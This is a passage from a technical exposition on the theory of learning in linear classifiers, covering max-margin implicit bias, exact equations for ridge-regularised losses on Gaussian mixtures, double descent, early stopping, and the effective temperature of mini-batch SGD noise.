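w(t) ≈ ŵ ln t,

where ŵ is the shortest vector for which y_μ ŵ·x_μ/√d is at least 1 on every training example. An example's distance from the hyperplane is y_μ w·x_μ/|w|. Once the smallest product is fixed, the shortest vector therefore gives the largest distance, so ŵ is the max-margin classifier. The result holds for any separable training set, any initial weights and any sufficiently small learning rate.

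The weights converge to the max-margin direction because the loss has an exponential tail. A correctly classified example contributes about e^(−yh) to the gradient. Once the weights have grown to gŵ, an example at the margin contributes e^(−g), and one 50% farther away contributes e^(−1.5g). At g = 10 the nearer example has about 150 times as much influence. Eventually only the nearest examples, called support vectors, matter, and the weights become a sum of these examples with positive coefficients, which satisfies the optimality conditions for the max-margin problem. Because g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g), it increases as the logarithm of training time.

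The turn toward the max-margin direction is extremely slow. The training loss falls as 1/t, but the deviation from that direction usually falls only as 1/ln t. Halving the deviation therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Soudry and colleagues suggest that this may explain why further training can help after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on small photographs for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The held-out loss more than doubled, because the network assigned higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. But a larger margin doesn't always mean a lower test error. For two Gaussian clusters with Δ = 0.5 and α = 2, the max-margin classifier has an error of 0.167, compared with 0.103 after the first step from zero weights.

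The end point also depends on the loss and the algorithm. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that gradient descent does not converge to the max-margin direction when the loss has a tail much heavier than exponential. For the exponential loss, they speed up convergence to a rate of ln t/√t by enlarging the steps as the gradient shrinks. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, momentum did not change the final direction, but the optimiser Adam ended at a different separating hyperplane. With squared loss and fewer examples than dimensions, many finite weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest one.

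Saharon Rosset and colleagues showed in 2004 that a vanishing ridge penalty leads to the same max-margin direction. One can therefore find the end point of unpenalised training by minimising the loss at positive λ and then letting λ go to zero. Convergence is also slow in this limit. When Mignacco and colleagues calculated the error for separable clusters with logistic loss, it was still changing when λ was about 10⁻¹⁰.

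### Equations for the final classifier

To find the minimum, one can fix m and q, calculate the lowest training loss that any weight vector with these values can reach, and then minimise over m and q. Calculating that loss is difficult because all n examples share the same weights. Mignacco and colleagues do it with Yehoram Gordon's comparison lemma, which Panahi later extended to whole training runs.

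They first write the convex loss as a maximum over straight lines, with one slope u_μ for each example. Training becomes a contest in which w minimises and u maximises, and the noise in the data enters only through the sum Σ u_μ z_μ·w. Gordon's lemma compares this problem with a simpler one, in which

|u| g·w + |w| s·u

replaces the sum. Here g and s are independent vectors of d and n standard normal numbers, so n + d random numbers replace nd. Because the training problem is convex, both problems have the same minimum in the high-dimensional limit.

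The weights are now easy to eliminate. For given m and q, the part of w perpendicular to the cluster centre should point directly against g, which makes g·w equal to −d√(q − m²). This leaves a separate problem for each example, and the average over examples becomes an expectation.

For balanced clusters, let h now be the label times the output on a new example, a normal variable with mean m and variance Δq. Let v be the same product for a training example, and let f = −ℓ′(v). Their equations are then equivalent to

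v = h + γf,

m = (αγ/Δ) E[f],

q = m² + (αγ²/Δ) E[f²],

λγ/Δ = 1 − α E[1 − dv/dh].

The first line is the end point of the cavity equation from dynamical mean-field theory. The number γ measures an example's total effect on its own output. The test error is the probability that h is negative, and the training error is the probability that v is negative.

Mignacco and colleagues prove that the solution is unique. The replica method gives the same equations without a proof. For the logistic loss one has to solve them numerically, but the unknowns are only three numbers, m, q and γ, instead of functions of two times.

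### Squared loss

With the squared loss ½(1 − v)², every average has a closed form. Define k = γ/(1 + γ). The first equation becomes

1 − v = (1 − k)(1 − h),

so k is the share of the gap between output and label that closes when an example joins the training set. The other equations reduce to

λ = Δ(1 − k)(1 − αk)/k,

m = αk/(Δ + αk),

q/m² = (1 + Δ/α)/(1 − αk²).

As λ falls from infinity to zero, k rises from 0 to the smaller of 1 and 1/α. It can't exceed 1/α because d weights can fit at most d labels exactly.

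The numerator 1 + Δ/α is the value of q/m² for the averaging classifier, which is Bayes-optimal here. The denominator therefore accounts for the entire increase in q/m² caused by too weak a penalty. This table gives the resulting test errors for Δ = 0.5.

| Sample ratio α | λ → 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ → ∞ (Bayes-optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.232 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.159 |
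| 1 | 0.500 | 0.283 | 0.188 | 0.133 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.084 |

When the penalty is almost zero, doubling the data from α = 0.5 to α = 1 raises the error from 0.24 to 0.5, the error of random guessing. This is the interpolation peak. The error then falls as α increases further, which is the second descent in "double descent". At α = 1 there are as many equations as weights, so exactly one weight vector fits all the labels, and it has to fit the noise as well. The overlap m is still 0.67, but q diverges and the noise overwhelms the signal. With fewer examples, more than one weight vector fits exactly, and the shortest is less extreme. An exact fit is impossible once there are more examples than weights, and the errors partly average out.

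A small penalty removes most of the peak. At α = 1, a penalty of 0.01 lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.283.

### When a hyperplane can separate the clusters

The logistic and hinge losses need only the correct sign on every example, not an exact value, so their training loss can reach zero well beyond α = 1. (The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − v).) Mignacco and colleagues calculate the largest sample ratio α* at which a separating hyperplane still exists. For balanced clusters their formula becomes

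α* = max over r of (1 − r²)/E[max(0, ζ − r/√Δ)²],

where ζ is standard normal and r is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the cluster centre. A larger r puts more examples on the correct side from the start. But it leaves less of the weight vector free to correct the others by exploiting accidental patterns in their noise. The best compromise gives the following thresholds.

| Noise variance Δ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | ∞ |
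|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold α* | 14.3 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2 |

When Δ is infinite, the labels carry no information about the inputs, so the best r is 0, the expectation is ½, and α* = 2. Thomas Cover found this value for random labels in 1965. If one cluster is smaller and the classifier can add a constant to its output, the threshold α* is higher, because the constant alone puts most examples on the correct side.

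Crossing the threshold affects the test error even though the distribution of new examples stays the same. At Δ = 1 and λ → 0, the equations give an error of 0.298 for the max-margin classifier at α = 1, 0.282 at α = 2 and 0.271 at the threshold of 3.7. Nearly quadrupling the data hardly helps because the classifier keeps fitting noise. Beyond the threshold a perfect fit is impossible and the logistic error falls faster, so its curve has a kink rather than a sharp peak like that of the squared loss. At α = 3.7 the unpenalised squared loss already has an error of 0.224. Mignacco and colleagues cite a proof that, without a penalty, no convex loss does better than the squared loss in the non-separable phase.

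Logistic loss can produce a real peak in error when the number of features varies instead of the number of examples. Deng and colleagues train on only the first p of d features, so each added feature brings both signal and another weight that can fit noise. In their main example, the error first falls as p grows, rises around the separability threshold, and then falls again, reaching its lowest value in the separable phase.

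### Why the strongest penalty is best for balanced clusters

In the table for squared loss, the error falls with every increase in λ. The formula for q/m² shows that it must do so at any α and Δ, because a larger λ gives a smaller k. Mignacco and colleagues find that the hinge and logistic losses also reach the Bayes-optimal error as λ goes to infinity. This seems odd because an infinite penalty shrinks the weights to zero.

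However, only the direction of the weights affects the labels. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss vanishes, so

λw = Σ f_μ x_μ/√d, with f_μ = −y_μ ℓ′(y_μ h_μ).

When λ is large, the weights and outputs are close to zero. The slope ℓ′ is then nearly the same for every example, so w points along the averaging vector, as it does after the first gradient step from zero weights. For squared loss with Δ = 0.5 and α = 2, a penalty of λ = 10 brings the error within 0.0005 of the optimum.

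*Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* reports the same behaviour for more than two clusters, provided they are equally common and have the same round noise.

### Unequal clusters

The advantage of a very large penalty disappears as soon as the clusters differ in size. The classifier then needs a constant b in its output, and the ridge penalty does not shrink b. Let ρ be the fraction of examples in the +1 cluster. For squared loss, Mignacco and colleagues derive

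b = (2ρ − 1)(1 − m).

For large λ, the overlap m is about α/λ when ρ is close to one half, so m goes to zero as λ grows, while b does not. Eventually b outweighs the other terms, and the classifier assigns every input to the larger cluster. Its error is then the fraction of inputs that belong to the smaller cluster.

Even a tiny imbalance between the classes makes the error rise at large λ. With α = 2 and ρ = 0.49, b is about −0.02, and m shrinks to the same size as b at λ ≈ 100. With ρ = 0.4999 this happens at λ ≈ 10,000. Mignacco and colleagues plot these cases for Δ = 0.3 and find that the range of good penalties widens as ρ approaches ½ and becomes unlimited only at exactly ½. Even when ρ = ½, real training sets are imbalanced by chance. The imbalance is typically 0.7% in a set of 20,000 examples, which matters once λ reaches a few hundred. The error therefore always rises at large λ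 in their simulations, and a practitioner has to tune λ or fix b at zero.

The direction of the weights also becomes less accurate. For squared loss with ρ = 0.2 and a very large λ, examples from the smaller cluster are weighted by 1.6 and the others by 0.4. The resulting direction is only as accurate as a plain average over 64% as many examples. Mignacco and colleagues find that for unequal clusters the best λ is finite, and that neither the squared nor the logistic loss reaches the Bayes-optimal error at any α. Plain averaging with the correct constant still reaches that error.

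### Labels from a teacher

For teacher-student data, Aubin and colleagues derive the corresponding equations, also with Gordon's lemma. With squared loss they reduce to a similar pair:

λ = (1 − k)(1 − αk)/k,

q/m² = (1 + π/(2α) − 2k)/(1 − αk²).

The denominator is the same as for the clusters, so the squared loss again has a peak at α = 1, where the error reaches ½ as λ goes to zero. But the numerator now falls as k rises, which favours a weaker penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best compromise,

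λ = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.5708,

for every α. Aubin and colleagues found this constant numerically. It is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels: the mismatch of 1 − 2/π that remains for the best linear student, divided by the variance 2/π of that student's output.

The two data models differ because minimizing the squared loss both averages y_μ x_μ and corrects for accidental correlations between the input coordinates in the training set. In the teacher-student model, the correction helps because the label depends on the whole input, so these correlations distort the average. In the mixture, y_μ x_μ is the cluster centre plus independent noise, so the average isn't distorted and the correction only amplifies the noise.

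The squared loss is a poor choice for teacher labels even with the best λ. At α = 2 its error is 0.186, compared with a Bayes-optimal error of about 0.175, and the gap widens with more data. For large α, Aubin and colleagues find errors of 0.2405/√α for squared loss with any fixed λ and 0.5005/α for the max-margin classifier. At α = 100 these formulas give 0.024 and 0.0050, compared with the Bayes-optimal 0.0044.

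The squared loss penalises outputs that are correct but larger than 1, so examples far from the teacher's boundary keep influencing the weights. With logistic or hinge loss and weak regularisation, the more informative examples near the boundary have the most influence.

For α up to 10, the error of logistic loss with the best λ exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by less than 0.0001. Hinge loss with the best λ does only slightly better than the max-margin classifier. For both losses, the best λ is finite and shrinks towards zero as α grows. Their error curves have no peak or kink, because the teacher's hyperplane always separates the data.

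This success depends on the teacher being linear. Aubin and colleagues also tested labels that are +1 when |u| exceeds 0.6745 and −1 otherwise. The logistic classifier never did better than guessing, whatever the penalty, although the Bayes-optimal error starts to fall once α exceeds about 1.4.

A penalty that suits one kind of data can therefore harm performance on another, even when the loss and the amount of data are the same. With squared loss at α = 2, raising λ from 0.57 to a very large value increases the error on teacher labels from 0.186 to 0.231. For two balanced clusters with Δ = 0.5, the same change lowers the error from 0.123 to 0.103. A vanishing penalty also raises the error much more for the clusters, where the max-margin classifier makes 62% more mistakes than the Bayes-optimal one at α = 2. For teacher labels, it makes only 13% more at large α.

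## How test error changes during training

Gradient descent without a penalty often produces a better classifier partway through training than at the end. Early stopping ends training near that point, before the test error rises again. Whether this helps, and when to stop, depends on what later training adds to the weights. Regression with squared loss shows this most clearly, because one can solve the whole run by hand.

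### Every direction learns at its own rate

Suppose the teacher and the student both output the weighted sum itself, and the labels are y = u + σξ, as in the learning-rate example. This time the student trains on the same n examples throughout, using full-batch gradient flow without a ridge penalty. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solve this problem with the matrix

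A = Σ x_μ x_μᵀ/d,

which describes how much the training inputs vary in each direction. The input distribution has the same variance in every direction, but a finite training set varies more in some directions than in others by chance. The eigenvectors of A are a set of perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue κ of each one measures the variation along it.

Let a be the student's weight along one eigenvector and a* the teacher's weight along it. Gradient flow then gives

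da/dt = κ(a* − a) + σ√κ ξ,

where ξ is now a standard normal number that combines the label noise of all the examples. It stays fixed during training. No other direction appears in the equation, so each one learns independently. Starting from zero, the solution is

a(t) = (1 − e^(−κt)) (a* + σξ/√κ).

In each direction, the student's weight approaches the teacher's value plus an error of typical size σ/√κ, at rate κ. If the teacher's weights have variance 1, the noise outweighs the signal in every direction where κ is smaller than σ², and these are also the directions the student learns most slowly. Early stopping works because the student learns the reliable directions first and has fitted little of the noise in the others when training ends.

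Averaging the squared difference between student and teacher over all directions gives the error over time:

e(t) = E[e^(−2κt) + (σ²/κ)(1 − e^(−κt))²].

During training, the first term, which is the part of the teacher that the student has not yet learned, falls, while the second, which is the label noise that the student has fitted, rises. In the high-dimensional limit, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, whose nonzero values lie between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)². For α below 1, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are zero. No training example has a component along the corresponding eigenvectors, so the weights in those directions never change.

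Overfitting is worst at α = 1, where the nonzero eigenvalues come arbitrarily close to zero and the error eventually grows without bound. With more or fewer examples, a gap separates the smallest nonzero eigenvalue from zero, which limits the noise the student can fit. Advani and Saxe compared the formula with 20 simulated runs at d = 300 for α = ½, 1 and 2, and found that they agreed very closely.

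### The best time to stop

For a single direction, minimising the two terms over t gives

t = ln(1 + κ/σ²)/κ.

At this time, the student has learned a fraction κ/(κ + σ²) of the final weight. A ridge penalty of λ = σ² gives the same fraction, and no method has a lower average error than this penalty when the teacher's weights and the label noise are Gaussian. The ridge penalty gives the best fraction in every direction at once, but a training run has only one stopping time, which can't be the best for every direction. For σ² = 0.2 and α = 2, the best stopping times range from about 0.6 in the fastest direction to 3.6 in the slowest.

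The compromise adds little error because overtraining barely affects the fast directions. Training forever raises the error from 0.033 to 0.034 in the fastest direction and from 0.54 to 1.17 in the slowest, which is worse than leaving the weight at zero. The table shows the error averaged over all directions for σ² = 0.2, calculated from the formula above. The error before training is 1.

| Sample ratio α | Best stopping time | Error at that time | Error with the best ridge penalty | Error without stopping |
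|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.626 | 0.622 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.367 | 0.358 | infinite |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.200 |

When Advani and Saxe also count the unavoidable label noise on new examples, the error from early stopping is always within 3% of the best ridge error at this noise level. They find that the best stopping time grows roughly as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio 1/σ², so cleaner data justify longer training, but not in proportion. In a direction with κ = 1, for example, reducing the noise variance from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the best stopping time from 1.8 to 3.9.

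The training error falls throughout the run, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. It also can't be used to judge how noisy the labels are. When α is below 1, the student can fit any labels, and the time it needs to reach a given small training error grows only logarithmically with the noise variance.

Without label noise, the second term vanishes and the test error in this model can only fall. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that in a linear model where the student works with random combinations of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves, the test error can rise and fall during training for a reason unrelated to fitting label noise.

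### Large initial weights

If the student starts from random weights of variance R, the first term in the formula becomes (1 + R)e^(−2κt). The initial weights are unrelated to the teacher's, so training has to remove them as well as learn the teacher's weights.

When α is below 1, training cannot change the student's weights in every direction. With α = 0.5, no label noise and R = 1, so that the student's initial weight vector is as long as the teacher's, the weights never change in half of the directions. After unlimited training, the error is still 2 in that half and 0 in the other, so the average error is 1. An untrained student with all its weights at zero has the same error.

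Advani and Saxe calculate how the lowest test error depends on R when the labels are nearly noiseless. It grows in proportion to 1 + R for α below 1 and as √(1 + R) at α = 1, but does not depend on R for α above 1. Early stopping therefore works well with scarce data only if the initial weights are small.

### Why two clusters behave differently

In regression, the student must learn both the length and the direction of the teacher's weight vector, so test error is always high after a very short training run. A classifier needs only the direction, and a single small step from zero weights already gives it the direction of the averaging vector. Whether further training helps depends on the data model.

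For teacher-student data with sign labels, training beyond the first step lowers test error at first, then raises it. The regression formulas still apply to the squared loss, with π/2 − 1 as the ratio of noise to signal. With two training examples per input dimension (α = 2), they give a test error of 0.231 after an infinitesimal first step, 0.186 at t = 1.5 and 0.206 at the end of training. The best ridge penalty also gives 0.186. The first step moves the weights along the label-weighted average of the inputs, which is distorted by accidental correlations between input coordinates. Further training corrects this distortion but also fits noise, which eventually has the larger effect on test error.

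For two balanced clusters, the average has no such distortion, so further training can only raise the test error. In Mignacco and colleagues' full-batch run with the logistic loss (α = 2, Δ = 0.5, λ = 0, η = 0.2), the test error is the Bayes-optimal 0.103 after the first step, then rises towards the max-margin classifier's 0.167.

The overlap m grows throughout this run, but the student's error rises because √q grows faster. In the first step, every example has the same weight in the sum. Later steps give more weight to examples that the student still classifies wrongly or with little confidence. These are mostly examples with unusual noise, which lengthens the weight vector without pointing towards the centre.

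The equations for the final classifier make this loss of accuracy precise. Combining the expressions for m and q gives

q/m² = 1 + (Δ/α) E[f²]/E[f]²,

where f is the size of an example's final correction. If all the corrections are equal, the last ratio is 1 and the error is Bayes-optimal. The more unequal they are, the fewer examples effectively contribute to the average. In the max-margin limit, only the support vectors still contribute, and an error of 0.167 corresponds to a ratio of about 4.6. The final classifier is then only as accurate as a plain average over 22% of the training set. Its angle to the true centre is about 47°, compared with 27° after the first step.

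### Different starts, same end

Mignacco and colleagues repeated the run with initial weights of variance R = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5. Larger initial weights led to a higher minimum test error during training. The first step shows why. Random initial weights have no overlap with the centre and misclassify half the examples on average. The average correction is therefore ½, and the first step gives m = ηα/2 = 0.2 for every R. But the squared norm q still includes nearly all of the initial weights. Calculating m and q gives the following values.

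| Initial variance R | Overlap m | Squared norm q | Test error after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.103 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.963 | 0.387 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.71 | 0.448 |

A student with large initial weights has to train until m is large enough to outweigh them. By then, its corrections have become unequal and it has started to fit noise. Test error is lowest when training balances these two effects, and this minimum rises as R grows.

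All the runs nevertheless end at the same error. On a convex loss, gradient flow never increases the distance between two runs that use the same examples, so the run from R = 5 stays within a fixed distance of the run from zero. Both weight vectors grow without limit because the clusters are separable at these settings, so the angle between them shrinks to zero. It shrinks slowly because their lengths grow only as the logarithm of time.

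In regression with α below 1, by contrast, the initial weights affect the error forever. The weights stop growing once the student fits the labels, so the initial part never becomes negligible.

### What a ridge penalty changes

A ridge penalty stops the weights from growing, which keeps the outputs small and the corrections nearly equal. It also shrinks the initial weights. Mignacco and colleagues compared λ = 0, 0.1 and 1 in runs starting from R = 0.01 and found that a stronger penalty lowers the error late in training. Small mini-batches have a similar effect, but they also slow training.

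The equations for the final classifier give a test error of 0.167 without a penalty, about 0.117 for λ = 0.1 and about 0.105 for λ = 1. With λ = 1, the final error is only about 0.002 above the Bayes-optimal error of 0.103, so stopping earlier could hardly reduce it.

A strong penalty can also help when the noise variance differs between directions, as long as no direction has a much larger variance than the rest. Under that condition, *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) gives an upper bound on the error that falls as the penalty increases. As the penalty goes to infinity, this bound approaches the bound for the averaging classifier.

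### Flipped labels and unequal variances

The curves above describe clusters with round noise and correct labels. In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) allow any noise covariance and flip each label with probability p below ½. They study how quickly the excess error, the trained classifier's error minus that of the best possible classifier w*, falls as n grows. The vector w* is the inverse noise covariance times the cluster centre. Training uses full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from zero weights. They focus on d ≥ n, where a hyperplane can always separate the training examples, even those with wrong labels.

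Their rule is to stop at the first step at which

|w| ≥ 4|w*|.

The factor 4 comes from a property of gradient descent on convex losses. A run that starts from zero stays closer to any given reference vector than it was at the start, as long as its training loss is higher than the reference vector's. During that time, its weights are therefore less than twice as long as the reference vector. Buna and colleagues use the minimiser of the expected logistic loss as the reference and prove that it points along w* and is at most twice as long. A run that has reached length 4|w*| must therefore have a training loss at least as low as the reference vector's. The last step adds at most 1 to the length, so the weights are also still short enough to limit overfitting.

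The resulting error depends on how quickly the noise variances decay from one direction to the next. Learning the directions with variance above some cutoff c costs an error of about 1/n for each direction, and ignoring the rest costs about c. The best cutoff balances the two costs:

- If the i-th variance falls as i^(−2a), with a above ½, the excess error falls as n^(−2a/(2a+1)).
- If the variances fall exponentially, it falls as (ln n)/n.

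Buna and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate for every possible centre. Early stopping is therefore optimal in these cases, up to a constant factor.

Any classifier that separates the training set can do much worse. The proof divides the weights into a few coordinates that contain the signal and many that contain only noise. Because the clusters overlap, any choice of signal weights alone leaves a fixed fraction of the examples clearly on the wrong side. The noise weights have to correct all of these examples at once, so they must be at least of order √(n/d) times as long as the signal weights. This tilts the classifier away from w* and produces an excess error of at least order n/d.

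When d is about n ln n, this lower bound is of order 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples. With early stopping and a = 1, halving the error takes only about 2.8 times as many examples. If d is much larger than n ln n, the lower bound is too weak to rule out a good separating classifier.

In an experiment with n = 972, d = 3,888 and 10% flipped labels, the excess error first fell and then rose as the student approached a perfect fit. This happened both when the variances fell as i^(−2) and when they fell exponentially. When Buna and colleagues varied n, the error at their stopping time closely followed the predicted rates.

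These theorems are finite-sample bounds with unspecified constants, so they cannot be used to calculate the error at n = 972 or how much early stopping reduces it. The equations of Mignacco and colleagues give both numbers, but only for round clusters in the high-dimensional limit. Neither result implies the other. With round noise and fixed α, even the Bayes-optimal error stays above the oracle error, so the excess does not vanish at any rate. The bounds show that early stopping still helps when some labels are wrong and variances are unequal, and that its advantage can grow with the amount of data.

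### Stopping without knowing the centres

One objection to the stopping rule of Buna and colleagues is that it depends on |w*|, which one can calculate only from the true centre and covariance. They acknowledge this and describe the result as proof that a good stopping time exists, not as a ready-to-use algorithm.

Choosing when to stop requires less information in the simplest models. For balanced round clusters, the best rule is to start from zero and stop after one step. Using this rule requires knowing that the clusters are balanced and round, but not knowing the centre. In the regression model, the best stopping time depends only on α and the noise level, and even a rough estimate of it helps. At α = 2 and σ² = 0.2, the error is 0.154 at the best time, about 0.175 at half that time, about 0.170 at twice that time, and 0.200 without stopping.

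Most theorems about data-based stopping rules are for regression. Buna and colleagues cite a 2014 rule by Garvesh Raskutti, Martin Wainwright and Bin Yu for non-parametric least squares, and a 2026 proof by Jingfeng Wu and colleagues that a data-based rule reaches the best possible rate for a range of power-law variances. Such proofs are easier in regression because the weights have an explicit solution and training and testing use the same loss. A classifier is trained on the logistic loss but tested on how many mistakes it makes. Buna and colleagues leave extending these guarantees to noisy classification as an open problem.

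In practice, one can hold out some examples and stop training when the error on them begins to rise. In the two-cluster model with d = 1,000, n = 2,000 and Δ = 0.5, holding out 200 examples reduces α from 2 to 1.8 and raises the lowest reachable error from 0.103 to 0.105. An error estimate from 200 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is too imprecise to find the exact minimum but good enough to detect most of the rise to 0.167.

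## What mini-batch noise does

Early stopping and a ridge penalty both limit how far a student fits the noise in its training set. Many researchers credit the randomness of mini-batches with a similar benefit. A common account describes SGD as gradient descent plus Gaussian noise of fixed strength:

dw = −∇L dt + √(2T) dB.

Here dB stands for small, independent Gaussian kicks, and the temperature T sets their size. Physicists call this a Langevin equation. The kicks are Gaussian by the central limit theorem, since a mini-batch gradient sums over many randomly chosen examples.

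The actual noise is easy to write down. In ordinary SGD the switch s_μ is 1 with probability b at each step, so the batch gradient deviates from its average by a sum of terms (s_μ − b) f_μ x_μ/√d. The covariance of this deviation is

b(1 − b) Σ f_μ² x_μ x_μᵀ/d.

Mini-batch noise depends on the current corrections f_μ, so it changes as the student learns. It acts only along the training inputs, so when there are fewer examples than dimensions, many directions receive no noise. The noise stops if the student fits every example well enough that all the corrections are zero, whereas under the Langevin equation with a fixed T, the weights would keep moving forever.

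Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, object that the varying-covariance approach takes the learning rate to zero in the equation of motion but keeps it finite in the strength of the noise. They also cite experiments in which SGD seemed to make occasional large jumps that Gaussian noise would not produce. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) avoids both problems because its equations contain the switches themselves.

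### Smaller batches on two clusters

Mignacco and colleagues trained the logistic classifier on two clusters with b = 1, 0.3 and 0.1, using persistent SGD, in which each example stays in the batch for a random time. They set α = 2, Δ = 0.5 and λ = 0. With smaller batches, the test error reached its minimum later. Near the end of the runs, at about t = 120, the test error was also lower than with full-batch training.

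Slower training could produce both effects without any noise. The update sums the batch's gradients without dividing by b, so on average the gradient from the data is b times its full-batch value. For small learning rates and no ridge penalty, ordinary SGD therefore follows the same path as full-batch training but takes 1/b times as long. At t = 120, a run with b = 0.1 would be where full-batch training was at t = 12, still converging to the same max-margin classifier. The plots compare runs at equal t, so they don't separate the effect of noise from that of slower training. Comparing runs at equal bt would come much closer.

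One can estimate what the noise does on its own from the early part of training. Starting from zero weights, every correction is close to ½ at first, so the weights are a sum of the products y_μ x_μ, each multiplied by the time T_μ that the example has spent in the batch. Full-batch training gives every example the same time, which is Bayes-optimal here. With unequal times,

q/m² = 1 + (Δ/α) E[T_μ²]/E[T_μ]².

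For ordinary SGD, the last ratio is 1 + η(1 − b)/(bt), which approaches 1 as the differences between examples even out. The ratio falls more slowly when examples stay in or out of the batch for longer.

At b = 0.3, η = 0.2 and t = 3, the overlap is about 0.9 and the corrections are starting to differ between examples. The formula gives a test error of 0.106 for ordinary SGD and, for persistent SGD, 0.117 if examples stay out of the batch for an average time τ of 1.7 and 0.134 if τ is 6.7. Full-batch training has an error of 0.103. These figures ignore the initial weights and the differences between corrections, but their order matches the simulations of Mignacco and colleagues. At b = 0.3, the lowest test error during training fell as they shortened τ from 6.7 to 1.7, and the results approached those of ordinary SGD.

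On this problem, mini-batch noise makes the best classifier reached during a run slightly worse. Small batches do better late in training at least partly because they delay overfitting, and stopping a full-batch run early gives a lower error in less time.

### Three clusters and a hidden change in the penalty

The three-cluster problem is harder because no single hyperplane can solve it. Half of the inputs come from a cluster centred at the origin and have the label −1. The rest come in equal parts from clusters centred at v*/√d and −v*/√d, and both of these have the label +1. The classifier is

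ŷ = sign(h² − L²), with h = w·x/√d.

The classifier assigns −1 to a strip around the origin, where |h| is below the fixed threshold L, and +1 to both sides. Training minimises the logistic loss of y(h² − L²) plus the ridge term. For an example labelled +1, this loss peaks at h = 0 and falls on either side, so the total loss is not convex.

The test error is

½ erfc(L/√(2Δq)) + ¼ [erf((L − m)/√(2Δq)) + erf((L + m)/√(2Δq))].

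The first term counts inputs from the middle cluster that land outside the strip, and the second counts inputs from the outer clusters that land inside it. Unlike in the two-cluster problem, the length of the weights matters, because L is fixed. For example, with Δ = 0.05 and L = 0.7, the weights w = v* point in exactly the right direction but misclassify 4.6% of inputs. Making them 40% longer moves the boundaries to halfway between the centres and lowers the error to 1.9%.

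Starting from a full-batch run with α = 3 and λ = 0.1, Mignacco and colleagues compared reducing b to 0.3 or 0.2 with keeping the full batch and raising λ to 0.2 or 0.3. They found that both changes affected the test error in a similar way and led to smaller weights, and took this as further evidence that small batches act as a regulariser.

The resemblance is real, but randomness may not be the cause. Because the update does not divide by b, a smaller batch weakens the data term and leaves the ridge term at full strength. With λ = 0.1, the average update balances the two terms as a full-batch run would with λ = 0.33 when b = 0.3, and with λ = 0.5 when b = 0.2. Such penalties should produce smaller weights even without noise. The noise may still influence which minimum of the non-convex loss training finds, but this comparison can't show that. Testing it would require dividing the batch gradient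 by b, or comparing each run with a full-batch run at penalty λ/b.

### Measuring the noise as a temperature

To measure the strength of the noise, Mignacco and Urbani use a relation from the physics of heat. In a system at equilibrium, the same thermal kicks determine how quickly the system forgets its past state and how much it fluctuates. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem therefore links the correlation function C to the response function R:

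R(t,t′) = −(1/T) ∂C(t,t′)/∂t, for t later than t′.

A single weight that follows dw = −cw dt + √(2T) dB gives a simple check of the fluctuation-dissipation relation. Once the weight has settled, its correlation function (T/c) e^(−c(t − t′)) and its response function e^(−c(t − t′)) satisfy the relation.

Integrating the relation gives a practical measurement. Let χ(t,t′) be the total response at time t to a constant push that started at t′. Once the system is in a steady state, so that q no longer changes,

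χ(t,t′) = [q − C(t,t′)]/T.

In equilibrium, a plot of χ against C is a straight line with slope −1/T. SGD is not an equilibrium process, so its plot may not be straight, but one can check by computing both functions from DMFT. If the plot is straight, its slope defines an effective temperature. Mignacco and Urbani use this number only as a measure of noise and leave open whether it behaves like a temperature in other ways.

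They apply the method to two clusters that no hyperplane can separate (α = 6, Δ = 1, λ = 1). The loss is the squared hinge loss, which is ½(κ − v)² if the product v = yh is below a margin κ, and zero otherwise. For ordinary SGD, the plot is a straight line. The effective temperature rises with the learning rate and goes to zero as the learning rate does. Among batch fractions b from 0.1 to 0.99, the temperature is highest, and the noise strongest, at an intermediate value, which they describe as quite surprising.

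The covariance formula explains most of it. For a small learning rate it gives roughly

T ≈ (η/2) b(1 − b) αΔ E[f²].

The equations for the final classifier, with κ = 1 and the penalty λ/b, give an estimate of E[f²]. At η = 0.1 and b = 0.1 the estimate is 0.015, which matches the value Mignacco and Urbani report. It rises to 0.030 at b = 0.4 and falls back to 0.018 at b = 0.8. The factor b(1 − b) appears because the update sums the gradients in the batch. Practitioners usually average them, which changes the factor to (1 − b)/b, and this keeps growing as the batch shrinks. The maximum at intermediate b therefore comes from summing the gradients and is not a general property of SGD.

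The same convention probably explains why, in their simulations on this problem, SGD with b = 0.3 and full-batch training ended with different losses, test errors and weights, even at very small learning rates where the effective temperature was close to zero. Without division by b, the two methods minimise different losses, with penalties of 3.3 and 1. They report no such discrepancy in phase retrieval, where the update does divide by b.

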